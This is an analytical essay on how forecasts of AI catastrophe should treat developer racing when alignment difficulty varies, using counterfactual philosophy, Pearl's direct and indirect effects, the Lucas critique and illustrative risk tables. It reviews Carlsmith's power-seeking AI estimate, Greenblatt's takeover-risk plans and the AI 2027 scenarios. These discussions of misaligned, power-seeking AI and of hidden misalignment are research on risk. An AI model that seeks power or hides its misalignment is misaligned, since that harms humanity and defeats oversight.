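The sentence is compatible with another plausible one, that if alignment were harder, the race would be slower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) has an example that helps explain why. A dry match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. The extra condition changes which situations we have to consider, and so does "and the race were the same."

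Varying difficulty while holding competition fixed is contradictory only if everything else that drives the race must also stay the same. In the linear feedback model described earlier, raising the evidence of difficulty from 0.75 to 0.90 lowers race intensity from 0.67 to 0.47. Intensity can stay at 0.67 only if something outside the model adds 0.12 to it. Anyone who holds the race fixed while the evidence of difficulty grows is assuming such an outside influence, and it is fair to ask what it is.

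### The closest world in which alignment is harder

The philosopher David Lewis proposed that an "if it were" sentence is true when its conclusion holds in the possible worlds that satisfy the "if" part and otherwise differ least from ours. It is hard to say which differences count, so in 1979 Lewis ranked them. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature, the second is to keep as much of history as possible exactly as it was, and the third is to avoid even small breaches. Rough resemblance to our world counts for little or nothing.

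In ordinary cases, this ranking keeps the past as it was until just before the supposed change. A tiny "miracle" then brings about the change, and later events follow the usual laws. For example, if someone had struck the match, the room would still have contained oxygen, and the match would have lit.

Lewis's account gives only limited support to holding the race fixed, because it holds the past fixed but not the future. If alignment became harder tomorrow, developers would face new evidence and costs, and the race would change as they reacted. Someone who wants the race to stay the same has to add that as a condition.

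Lewis also discouraged "backtracking", or reasoning from a supposed change to whatever must have caused it. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A thrill-seeking friend who has no wish to die sits on the edge of a high roof with no net below. If the friend had jumped, the fall would have been fatal. But one could reply that the friend would have jumped only with a net in place, and so would have survived. People disagree about hard alignment in much the same way. Some imagine today's developers facing a harder problem, while others reply that developers facing a harder problem would have taken precautions.

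Lewis allowed the second kind of answer only in special contexts. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, sees no problem with accepting both kinds together. For example, if Adlai Stevenson had been President in 1953, he would have won the election in 1952. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that Lewis's ranking often fails to keep the past fixed even in ordinary cases, because of the physics of irreversible processes. So Lewis's account can't by itself settle whether we may imagine a different past.

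#### What would have to be different about the past

Alignment difficulty fits Lewis's account badly because it isn't an event that happens at a particular time. It presumably depends on how neural networks learn, so if alignment were harder, it would have been harder all along, and some past experiments would probably have come out differently. If researchers have published 20 relevant experiments, and each had a one in ten chance of giving a different result in the harder world, the chance that all 20 would have come out the same is only 12%.

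If we imagine that alignment is harder, how much of the past we must also change depends on which part of the problem is harder. If it had been much harder to make early models follow instructions, companies would have noticed years ago, and their products would have been late or expensive. But if only systems smarter than their overseers are harder to align, the evidence up to 2025 could have been identical. It therefore helps to specify when the extra difficulty appears. For example, if we suppose that the systems of 2030 turn out to be harder to align than people expect, we don't have to change the past, and the race stays the same until developers begin to notice.

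Most forecasters are asking a different question. They don't know how hard alignment is, and they want to know what will happen if it is hard. The encyclopedia contrasts two sentences about President Kennedy's assassination. The first is "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," which is true because we know that somebody killed him. It doesn't follow that "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." We judge the first sentence by keeping what we know and working out what else must be true.

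"If alignment is hard" works like the first sentence. It holds fixed everything people had observed by December 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, the pauses in training and the autumn's new models. The race so far is the same whether alignment is easy or hard, because we have already seen it, but the future race could differ.

Reading the sentence this way also avoids a technical problem. How hard alignment is may follow from mathematics, in which case it could not have been different. On the standard theories, a sentence of this kind is true whenever its "if" part is impossible, so "risk would be lower" would be as true as "risk would be higher". Some philosophers reject this result, but a forecaster can ignore the dispute, because people can be unsure about a mathematical fact even if it could not have been otherwise.

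### Controlled, natural and total effects

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, offers a way to state exactly what one is holding fixed. The method starts with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A small one for alignment has three chains:

- difficulty → risk
- difficulty → evidence and alignment tax → race → risk
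- prize, rivals and laws → race → risk

This leaves out the race's influence on later evidence and on the tax. One could add it by giving each year its own variables.

An intervention sets one of the variables from outside. To set the race, we delete every arrow that points to it and give it a value, then work out what happens to risk. Difficulty still affects risk through the first chain, but no longer through the race.

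Suppose the chance of catastrophe depends on difficulty and the race as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Slow race | Fast race |
|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment | 2% | 5% |
| Hard alignment | 15% | 40% |

Suppose also that developers race fast if alignment is easy and slow down if they can see that it is hard. Let *Y*(*d*, *r*) be the risk at difficulty *d* and race *r*, and let *R*<sub>easy</sub> and *R*<sub>hard</sub> be the races that developers would run in each world. There are then three ways to measure how much difficulty adds to risk:

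$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Total effect} &= Y(\text{hard}, R_{\text{hard}}) - Y(\text{easy}, R_{\text{easy}}) = 15 - 5 = 10 \text{ points}\\
\text{Controlled effect at } r &= Y(\text{hard}, r) - Y(\text{easy}, r) = 35 \text{ points if fast, } 13 \text{ if slow}\\
\text{Natural direct effect} &= Y(\text{hard}, R_{\text{easy}}) - Y(\text{easy}, R_{\text{easy}}) = 40 - 5 = 35 \text{ points}
\end{aligned}
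$$

The charge of ambiguity is therefore fair, because "if the race were the same" could refer to the controlled effect at either speed or to the natural direct effect, and the answer could be 13 points or 35. The total effect can even have the opposite sign from these. If slowing down reduced the risk in the hard world to 4%, the hard world would be slightly safer than the easy one, though it would still be more dangerous if both moved at the same speed.

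Pearl explains the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when taking the drug, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect holds aspirin at a chosen level, so the drug works if a doctor gives the patient aspirin whether or not the patient takes the drug.

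In the alignment example, the natural direct effect equals the controlled effect at a fast race only because every easy world has a fast race. If half of the easy worlds had a treaty that kept the race slow, the controlled effects would still be 35 and 13 points, but the natural direct effect would be their average, 24 points.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* builds on work by James Robins and Sander Greenland. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), they asked in 1992 how much of the benefit of quitting smoking would remain if quitting did not also change people's blood pressure. Their definition supposes that blood pressure "(somehow)" takes the value it would have had anyway. They showed that the total effect is the sum of this direct part and an indirect part. In the alignment example, the direct part is 35 percentage points. The indirect part is −25 percentage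 points, because developers' restraint lowers the risk in the hard world from 40% to 15%.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention. A writer who assumes that developers would race the same way whether alignment is hard or easy should therefore be able to describe what would keep that race going in the hard case.

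#### Observing a fast race

Making the race fast in every hard world is also different from looking only at hard worlds where it is already fast. Suppose half of the hard worlds have capable governments, which slow the race, and the other half have weak ones, which don't. If the race were fast, the risk would be 30% under a capable government and 50% under a weak one. Making the race fast in every hard world therefore gives an average risk of 40%, as in the table. But someone who looks only at hard worlds where the race is already fast will find only weak governments and a risk of 50%. A forecaster who imagines a hard world where the race hasn't slowed may likewise be picturing only weak governments, and blaming the race for harm that comes partly from weak government.

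### Changing one cause at a time

Pearl's method assumes that one can change the race without changing how the rest of the diagram works. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend this assumption, which they call modularity. In their view, each equation in a correct causal model describes a separate mechanism, so it should be possible in principle to disrupt one mechanism without changing the others.

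Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher, objects that in many real systems one process can't be changed without changing others. One of her examples is a carburettor, where the shape of a chamber affects several flows, so an engineer who reshapes it to alter one flow alters the others too.

AI development has similar overlaps. The same chips serve capability research and safety research, and reinforcement learning both makes models more capable and can teach them to cheat. Suppose a government slows the race in the hard world by limiting computing power. If the limit only slowed the race, the risk would fall from 40% to 15%. But if it also left safety researchers short of computing power, the risk might fall only to 25%. An analyst who attributed the whole change to the slower race would then conclude that slowing down reduces the risk by 15 percentage points instead of 25. Philosophers sometimes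 call an intervention that disturbs several causes at once "fat-handed".

One remedy is to list everything that an intervention changes. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) prove that any intervention in their models can be built from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing the rule or probabilities that govern it, adding a variable and removing one. A treaty that capped speed, moved researchers to safety work and created inspectors would combine several of these operations. Such a list helps only if we already know what the treaty would change, which is mostly guesswork for a treaty that nobody has tried.

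Holding the race fixed still makes sense despite Cartwright's objection, but the objection does mean that the result depends on how someone fixes it. A rule that delays every release by three months would probably come closer to changing only the race than a limit on chips would, though even a delay would give researchers more time to find problems.

### The economists' version of the complaint

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to predict the effects of policies from past data. In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo called a relation "autonomous" to the extent that it continues to hold when the rest of the system changes. He took the term from his colleague Ragnar Frisch. Haavelmo compared the economy to a car. Testing a car on level ground can reveal an accurate relation between the accelerator's position and the car's top speed. That relation will fail if something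 in the engine changes, but the laws of friction and heat will still hold.

Models of AI races contain both kinds of relation. Jensen and colleagues' formula relating computing power to safety describes the technology, so it may stay the same when a new rival appears or a law passes. The share of computing power that developers spend on safety is much less autonomous, because it depends on the alignment tax, their rivals and their beliefs. An estimate for a world where alignment is much harder is therefore unreliable if it assumes today's safety budgets.

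The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known version of the complaint in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976, and economists now call it the Lucas critique. Among other things, he was challenging the belief that governments could permanently raise output by accepting more inflation. Suppose firms produce 0.5% more than usual for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds their expectations. If they expect 2% and get 4%, output rises by 1%, and past data will show a reliable link between inflation and output. But if the government keeps inflation at 4%, firms come to expect it, and the extra output disappears.

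Lucas argued that economists who treat behaviour as stable assume that people's views of the shocks they face stay the same when the true pattern of shocks changes, which he called an "extreme assumption". Holding the race fixed while difficulty varies requires a similar assumption, that developers' views of alignment stay the same when its actual difficulty is different.

Lucas thought the problem he described was only occasionally significant for short-term forecasts, because people usually take time to adapt. A forecaster who ignored the alarm of summer 2026 and assumed that companies would keep releasing models at about the same pace would have been roughly right about the autumn. But Lucas also warned that some responses are immediate, as OpenAI's first restrictions after the break-in were.

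Lucas expected people's responses to be predictable only when they understood what had changed. If a government changes course without announcing a pattern, people learn about it gradually, and outsiders can't forecast their reactions well. Developers usually learn about alignment difficulty gradually too, through scattered and surprising results. The Lucas critique therefore gives good reason to expect the race to change as alignment difficulty changes, but little help in predicting by how much.

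Lucas also treated the government's policy as set from outside the model. In a 1984 paper, the economist Herschel Grossman pointed out that governments make choices too, so a full model should explain their policies. The same applies to a treaty that is supposed to hold the AI race fixed. Governments are more likely to sign one if they can see that alignment is hard, so the treaty may be a response to difficulty.

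### Hidden and visible difficulty

Lucas's "extreme assumption" is correct when developers see the same evidence and face the same costs whether alignment is easy or hard, because the race is then the same in both cases. The total effect of difficulty equals the natural direct effect, and both equal the controlled effect at the speed developers have chosen.

Both conditions are necessary. If a standard precaution reduces performance by 15% in one world and 10% in the other, developers who accept a loss of up to 12% skip it only in the first world, even if their beliefs about danger are the same in both.

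*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) distinguishes these situations formally. Visible difficulty is like a "pre-policy" intervention, in which the players learn of a change before they choose what to do, so one changes the game first and then works out how they would play it. Hidden difficulty is like a "post-policy" intervention, in which the players have already chosen, so one works out their choices in the old game and then makes the change. One of the paper's examples of the post-policy kind is forcing a worker to go to university without informing the employer's hiring system.

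In the two-developer game described earlier, the outcome depends heavily on whether the developers see a change in risk before they choose. Suppose the true risk when both race rises from 5% to 30%. If the rise is hidden, they choose as though the risk were still 5%, both race, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. If both can see the rise, they pause, which in this game removes the chance of catastrophe.

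However, a visible change can lead to more than one outcome. At a known risk of 15%, racing together and pausing together are both stable. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by giving a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. Even their small example of a worker and an employer has equilibria worth 5, 4 and 3.5 to the worker.

Mishra and colleagues extend the method to cases where difficulty is visible to some people and hidden from others. If the true risk rises to 15% but only one of the two developers notices, both still race, because the one that knows would rather race than pause alone. If the risk rises to 30%, the developer that notices pauses and the other races alone, so the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

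#### What could keep the race going

If both developers can see the difficulty or are burdened by it, something else must offset its effect for the race to stay the same, and the added risk depends on what that is. In the example, suppose developers who recognize the danger also find an easy precaution that lowers the risk of a joint race from 30% to 24%. They would still both pause at 24% unless something else changed.

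| What keeps the race the same | Risk if alignment is easier | Risk if alignment is harder | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers wrongly believe that the risk is still 5% | 5% | 30% | +25 |
| The prize for winning is nearly three times as large | 5% | 24% | +19 |
| A treaty allows only one joint project in either world | 3.3% | 16% | +12.7 |
| Nothing, so both developers pause | 5% | 0% | −5 |

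In the first row, developers misread the available evidence, perhaps because they want to keep going. They don't look for the extra precaution, so they face the full 30%. Better evidence, or a more honest reading of it, could end this race.

The developers in the second row already know the danger, so better evidence would not end their race. For racing to remain their only stable choice, the value of winning would have to rise from 1 to just over 2.8. A penalty for racing or an agreement to share the prize could stop them. Other conditions are also unlikely to stay the same if winning becomes that valuable, since new competitors would probably join.

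The treaty in the third row holds the race fixed at a different speed. Only one project runs, and in this game one project carries two-thirds of the risk that two do. So someone who says "the race is the same" with a treaty in mind is describing a safer pair of worlds than someone who imagines a fast race with deluded developers.

Developers believe that the risk is 5% both in the first row and when the difficulty is hidden. But when it is hidden, they haven't misread anything, because their evidence fits both worlds equally well. A franker discussion of existing results would not help them. Somebody would first have to invent a test that can tell the two worlds apart.

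A problem may also be hidden at first and become visible later. If warning signs appear only when a system is nearly ready for release, it is correct to assume until then that difficulty doesn't affect competition, but probably wrong to assume so afterwards.

### What the comparison is good for

Nobody can choose how hard alignment is, so to test whether the comparison is useless, we have to ask whether it helps with decisions people can make. In the table of invented risks for easy and hard alignment, the answer depends on the decision.

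Suppose a charity is considering research that would turn the hard problem into the easy one. Developers who had slowed down because alignment looked hard would speed up again, so the risk would fall from 15% to 5%. The charity would overestimate this 10-percentage-point reduction if it assumed the race would stay at the same speed. It would expect a reduction of 35 points if it assumed a fast race and 13 if it assumed a slow one.

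A regulator with the power to set the pace, by contrast, needs to know how much slowing down would reduce the risk at each level of difficulty, which is 25 percentage points if alignment is hard and 3 if it is easy. A comparison that holds the race fixed is appropriate here because the regulator would actually be holding it fixed. Similarly, a company that has privately discovered that alignment is hard could ask what would happen if it published the finding. If the other companies then slowed down, the risk would fall from 40% to 15%. Pearl mentions the opposite decision, in which a firm considers hiding a choice from a competitor and wants to know what would happen if the competitor didn't react.

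The best defence of holding the race fixed is that it isolates the technical contribution to risk. Crash testers similarly drive different cars into the same barrier at the same speed, although people who own safer cars may drive them faster. The test shows how well each car protects its occupants, though it doesn't predict how many people will die on the roads. Without such tests, a dangerous car could look safe because its owners drove carefully.

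Pearl gives a medical example of why a direct effect can be worth knowing. Doctors suspect that a contraceptive pill causes blood clots, but the pill also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots too. Its total effect therefore depends on how likely the women taking it would be to become pregnant without it. The direct effect is biological and more stable, so researchers can apply it to other populations. Similarly, if researchers knew how much a harder alignment problem adds to risk at a given speed, they could apply it to a race between two states, a race between ten companies or a single public project.

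Holding competition fixed can also serve as a stress test. A government may not want to rely on developers slowing down when alignment looks hard, since they might misread the evidence or distrust each other. It could reasonably ask how bad the outcome would be if they didn't slow down at all, as long as it doesn't treat the answer as a forecast.

This defence is limited because the technical contribution depends on the speed of the race. In the table, harder alignment adds 13 points in a slow race and 35 in a fast one, since haste does more damage when the problem is hard. An estimate of the technical contribution therefore means little unless it specifies the speed, which should be one that developers could plausibly keep up in the hard world. A test at full speed is more informative if developers can't see the difficulty than if they would all have to ignore obvious danger without being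 offered a prize for doing so.

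## What changes in estimates of AI catastrophe

A forecast of AI catastrophe has to account for how developers respond to what they learn, although holding the race fixed can be useful as a stress test. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. He rejected the idea, which people sometimes have, that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If people's conduct also depends on how hard alignment looks, the chance of a race will differ between a world where alignment is easy and one where it is hard.

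### The sum over difficulty and race intensity

Carlsmith's sum adds up the chance of failure at each level of difficulty *d*. Splitting each term by race intensity *r* gives

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_d P(d) \sum_r P(r \mid d)\,P(\text{catastrophe} \mid d, r)$$

The factor *P*(*r* | *d*) is the chance of a race of intensity *r* in a world where alignment has difficulty *d*. Replacing it with *P*(*r*), the overall chance of such a race, simplifies the estimate but treats that chance as the same at every level of difficulty.

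To see the shortcut's effect, suppose easy and hard worlds are equally likely and developers either race or pace themselves. The risks of catastrophe below, and everything calculated from them, are illustrative.

| | Developers race | Developers pace themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 5% | 1% |
| Alignment is hard | 60% | 20% |

The overall risk then depends on where the races happen:

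| Chance of a race if easy | Chance of a race if hard | Risk if easy | Risk if hard | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 3.4% | 44% | 23.7% |
| 80% | 40% | 4.2% | 36% | 20.1% |
| 40% | 80% | 2.6% | 52% | 27.3% |

The overall chance of a race is 60% in every row, so a forecaster could get that chance exactly right and still misjudge the risk by 3.6 percentage points in either direction. The risk depends heavily on which world the races happen in, because racing adds 40 points in the hard world and only 4 in the easy one.

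Let *h* be the chance that alignment is hard, *q*<sub>easy</sub> and *q*<sub>hard</sub> the chances of a race in each world, and Δ<sub>easy</sub> and Δ<sub>hard</sub> the risk that racing adds in each. The shortcut then overestimates the risk by

$$h(1-h)\,(q_{\text{easy}} - q_{\text{hard}})\,(\Delta_{\text{hard}} - \Delta_{\text{easy}})$$

In the second row, the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 36, or 3.6 points. It disappears if a race is equally likely in both worlds or equally harmful in both. The harm could be nearly equal if alignment were so hard that extra time hardly helped. If pacing lowered the hard world's risk only from 60% to 55%, the error would shrink to 0.1 points.

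Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some theoretical support for the second row, since a higher hazard favours pacing. But racing and pacing can both be stable, so a forecaster who accepted the model would still need to judge whether developers trust each other. The third row could be right if a harder problem mainly makes safety slower and more expensive, or leads each developer to believe that it must beat a less careful rival.

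### Whether a hard world looks hard

If alignment is hard, the chance of a race depends partly on whether anyone can tell. Suppose developers have an 80% chance of racing when alignment looks easy and a 40% chance when it looks hard. Suppose also that alignment always looks easy when it is easy, and that when it is hard, it looks hard in time to slow down with probability *v*. The overall risk of catastrophe is then (28.1 − 8*v*)%.

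The risk is 28.1% if the difficulty never shows and 20.1%, as in the second row of the table, if it always shows. A better test for hidden misalignment that raised *v* from 50% to 75% would therefore cut the overall risk by 2 percentage points without making any system easier to align.

Evidence that alignment is hard may also arrive when a race is already well under way. According to *Analysis of global AI governance strategies*, a state that first seeks a unilateral advantage will find it far harder to switch to cooperation or a moratorium later, because its bid intensifies the race. Suppose developers who discovered the difficulty late therefore still had a 60% chance of racing. Even if they discovered it in every world where alignment is hard, the risk would be 24.1%, the same as if they had discovered it early in half of those worlds.

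### What easier alignment is worth

Turning the hard problem into the easy one would cut the risk of catastrophe from 44% to 3.4%, or 40.6 percentage points, if the chance of a race stayed at 60%. If an easier problem made a race more likely, as in the second row, the risk would fall from 36% to 4.2%, or 31.8 points.

This resembles the way drivers take more risks in safer cars, but developers' increased racing explains little of the difference between the two gains. If developers had kept to a 40% chance of racing after the breakthrough, the risk would have fallen to 2.6%, so their increased racing adds only 1.6 percentage points. Most of the difference arises because developers had already made the hard world safer by slowing down, which left less risk for the breakthrough to remove.

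A charity that only wants to know whether such research does any good can ignore how developers respond, since the gain is large either way. Their response matters if the charity has a close alternative. Suppose alignment is hard and a grant has a one in a hundred chance of producing the breakthrough. The expected gain is about 0.41 points if the race stays fixed and 0.32 if developers respond. Another project that costs the same and removes 0.35 points would be worse than the grant if the race stays fixed, but better if developers respond.

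Partial progress is more troublesome because it can increase the risk by making a race more likely. Suppose research lowers the risk of catastrophe in the hard world from 60% to 50% with a race and from 20% to 15% without one. If the chance of a race stays at 40%, the risk falls from 36% to 29%. But if the progress persuades developers that they can keep AI aligned, and the chance of a race rises to 80%, the risk rises to 43%. The research increases the risk whenever it pushes the chance of a race above 60%.

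The forum post *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* acknowledges that good plans might give people an excuse to call for developing AI as fast as possible, which would be disastrous if the plans then failed. It still favours being open about them, because the potential seems worth the risk. That judgement is easier to defend if those who publish a plan also explain how it could fail.

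#### How long a delay is worth

Alignment difficulty also affects how long it makes sense to slow down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith weighs delay against two dangers that safe superintelligence might remove: death, which takes about 0.75% of people each year, and existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, whose yearly risk he puts at roughly 0.1%. From these figures, he estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

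At the stricter end of that range, pacing that removed 4 points of risk in the easy world would justify at most four years of delay, while the 40 points it removed in the hard world could justify up to 40 years. Carlsmith expects the benefits of delay to be largest early on and is much more confident about a few years of delay than about decades. A government that couldn't tell which world it was in would have to use the average, 22 points, which is far from the actual figure in either world.

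### Why risky-looking worlds may be the paced ones

Comparing forecasters' estimates of the risk if there is a race and the risk if there isn't can give a badly misleading measure of the benefit of pacing when developers slow down mostly because alignment is hard.

If the chance of a race is 80% in the easy world and 40% in the hard one, worlds with a race have an average risk of 23.3%, and a third of them are hard. Worlds where developers pace themselves have an average risk of 15.3%, and three-quarters of them are hard. Pacing therefore appears to remove 8 points of risk, but it would remove an average of 22 points if developers in every world paced themselves instead of racing. The simple comparison understates the benefit because developers pace themselves more often in the hard world, where the risk is higher, just as a medicine can look weak if mostly very sick people take it.

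The bias can go in the opposite direction if capable governments slow the race, as in the earlier example. A forecaster should therefore say whether "the risk if developers pace themselves" means the risk in worlds where developers would choose to pace themselves or in a world where something forces them to.

### How published estimates treat the race

#### Carlsmith's chain of premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance of catastrophe by 2070. It multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

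| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
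| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises and gets about a 5% chance of catastrophe. One premise is that aligned versions would be harder to build, and his 65% probability of serious damage assumes that premise is true. The method can therefore account for how alignment difficulty affects competition. His reasons for the 65% include pressure from less responsible developers and pessimism about international coordination. But he also expects early failures to alert people and thinks companies would have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes.

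However, a single figure covers all of these influences, so readers can't work out the chance of a race from it. If the other premises stayed the same, greater restraint that lowered the 65% to 40% would reduce the total from 5.1% to 3.2%, while fiercer rivalry that raised the 65% to 90% would increase the total to 7.1%.

The premise about difficulty also depends partly on competition, because whether a misaligned system looks attractive to deploy depends on regulation, liability and what rivals are doing, as well as on the technology. A fierce enough race could make the premise true without making alignment any harder. The chain also leaves out any catastrophe that happens when the premise is false, which is one reason Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound. In the worked example, it would leave out the 5% and 1% risks of the easy world.

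Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less closely related than they are. Someone makes this mistake if they accept that alignment is hard but then picture today's companies and governments when judging what happens next. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, so it's unclear whether he had come to expect a harder problem or a worse response.

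#### Carlsmith's later work

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith defines a civilization's competence as the range of alignment problems on which it would avoid failure. This includes its ability to restrain AI development when safety requires it. The definition considers each problem separately, so it allows people to respond differently to different problems. For simplicity, though, Carlsmith sometimes places problems on a single scale of hardness and civilizations on a single scale of competence. This can hide how people's response depends on the problem, since a civilization might cope with a very hard problem that was visible early but fail on a milder one that stayed hidden.

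In his 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith explicitly treats competition as a choice. In one example, a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The difficulty of alignment is the same in all three cases. Carlsmith also expects that political will could change dramatically as evidence of danger accumulates, which would make restraint more likely in worlds where the danger is visible.

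#### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders its scenarios by how much political will there is to address the risk. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work, while Plan B relies on the US government to secure one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D leaves the work to a small team with little support inside a company, and in Plan E almost nobody is trying. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

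In these estimates, risk depends heavily on race intensity, but they take political will as given and average over how hard alignment might be. Estimating overall risk also requires the probability of each plan, which probably depends on how hard alignment looks. If governments cooperate mainly when they see serious danger, Plan A will tend to occur in worlds where alignment is hard, and the 68-point gap between Plans A and E would understate how much political will helps. If the governments that cooperate are unusually capable in general, the gap could overstate how much it helps.

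Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go towards Plans C and D. That advice also depends on how likely each plan is, so a visible failure that made international cooperation much more likely would strengthen the case for preparing Plan A.

#### The AI Futures Project's scenarios

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes one detailed future with two endings. After researchers find evidence that the leading company's AI is misaligned, the people in charge either continue at full speed or slow down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Both endings follow from the same technical facts, so comparing them is closer to testing the effect of the race at one level of alignment difficulty than to averaging over worlds where alignment is easy and worlds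 where it is hard.

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), assumes that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and use the time to work on alignment and spread power more widely. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a "wake-up period" in the late 2020s, when AI disrupts jobs and strengthens cyberattacks. In response, the two governments choose a deal over racing, sabotage or a complete shutdown.

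The group presents the plan as a recommendation, so its safer outcome can't be averaged with those of *AI 2027* as though each were equally likely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group knows that a divided Congress and tensions with China stand in the plan's way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, according to Lawfare. A forecaster would need that probability to include the scenario in an overall estimate, and would need separate probabilities for worlds where the danger is obvious and worlds where it isn't.

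Countries might still race in secret after signing a deal. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding in its scenario, and concludes that such a project wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader replied on the group's blog that China might sign anyway, keep a secret project going and benefit from slowing America down even if the project failed. If that is right, forecasters who assume that every signatory will keep to the agreed pace will underestimate the risk.

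### What a forecaster should state

A forecast should specify whose beliefs about difficulty would change, because beliefs can differ a lot within a company, as well as among companies and governments. Shortly before joining Anthropic in 2025, Carlsmith wrote that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than what he took to be the median view there. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If only Anthropic came to believe this, its rivals could keep racing, so it matters whether the change occurs at one developer, at all of them, or in a government able to bind them.

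A forecast of AI catastrophe should say what evidence to expect, and by when, if alignment is hard and if it is easy. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely, and expects a clear warning by 2029 with a probability of 70% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. If no warning has come by then, the forecaster's probability that alignment is hard should fall from 50% to 27%. Anyone who expects warnings to slow the race if alignment is hard should therefore count their absence as evidence that it is easy. A forecaster who thinks warnings are no more likely if alignment is hard has no reason to assume that fear will slow the race in that case.

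The forecaster then has to give the chance of a race in each world and define "race" in a way others can check, such as by whether the leading developers have accepted and kept to a limit on speed. For example, a forecaster might give alignment a 50% chance of being hard, and developers a 50% chance of recognizing this in time if it is. If the chance of a race is 40% when they recognize it and 80% otherwise, the risks in the worked example give an overall estimate of 24.1%. Someone who disagrees can see which number to dispute.

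Publishing an estimate of the chance of a race can also change that chance. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, suppose that a country that rushes is sure to finish first, and that it cares only about avoiding extinction. Rushing carries a 50% risk. Holding back carries a 10% risk if the rival also holds back and a 60% risk if the rival rushes, so holding back is safer as long as the chance that the rival rushes is below 80%. A government that trusted a forecast of 75% would hold back, while one that trusted a forecast of 85% would rush. If both governments trusted the 85% forecast, both would rush, and the forecast would have helped cause the race it predicted.
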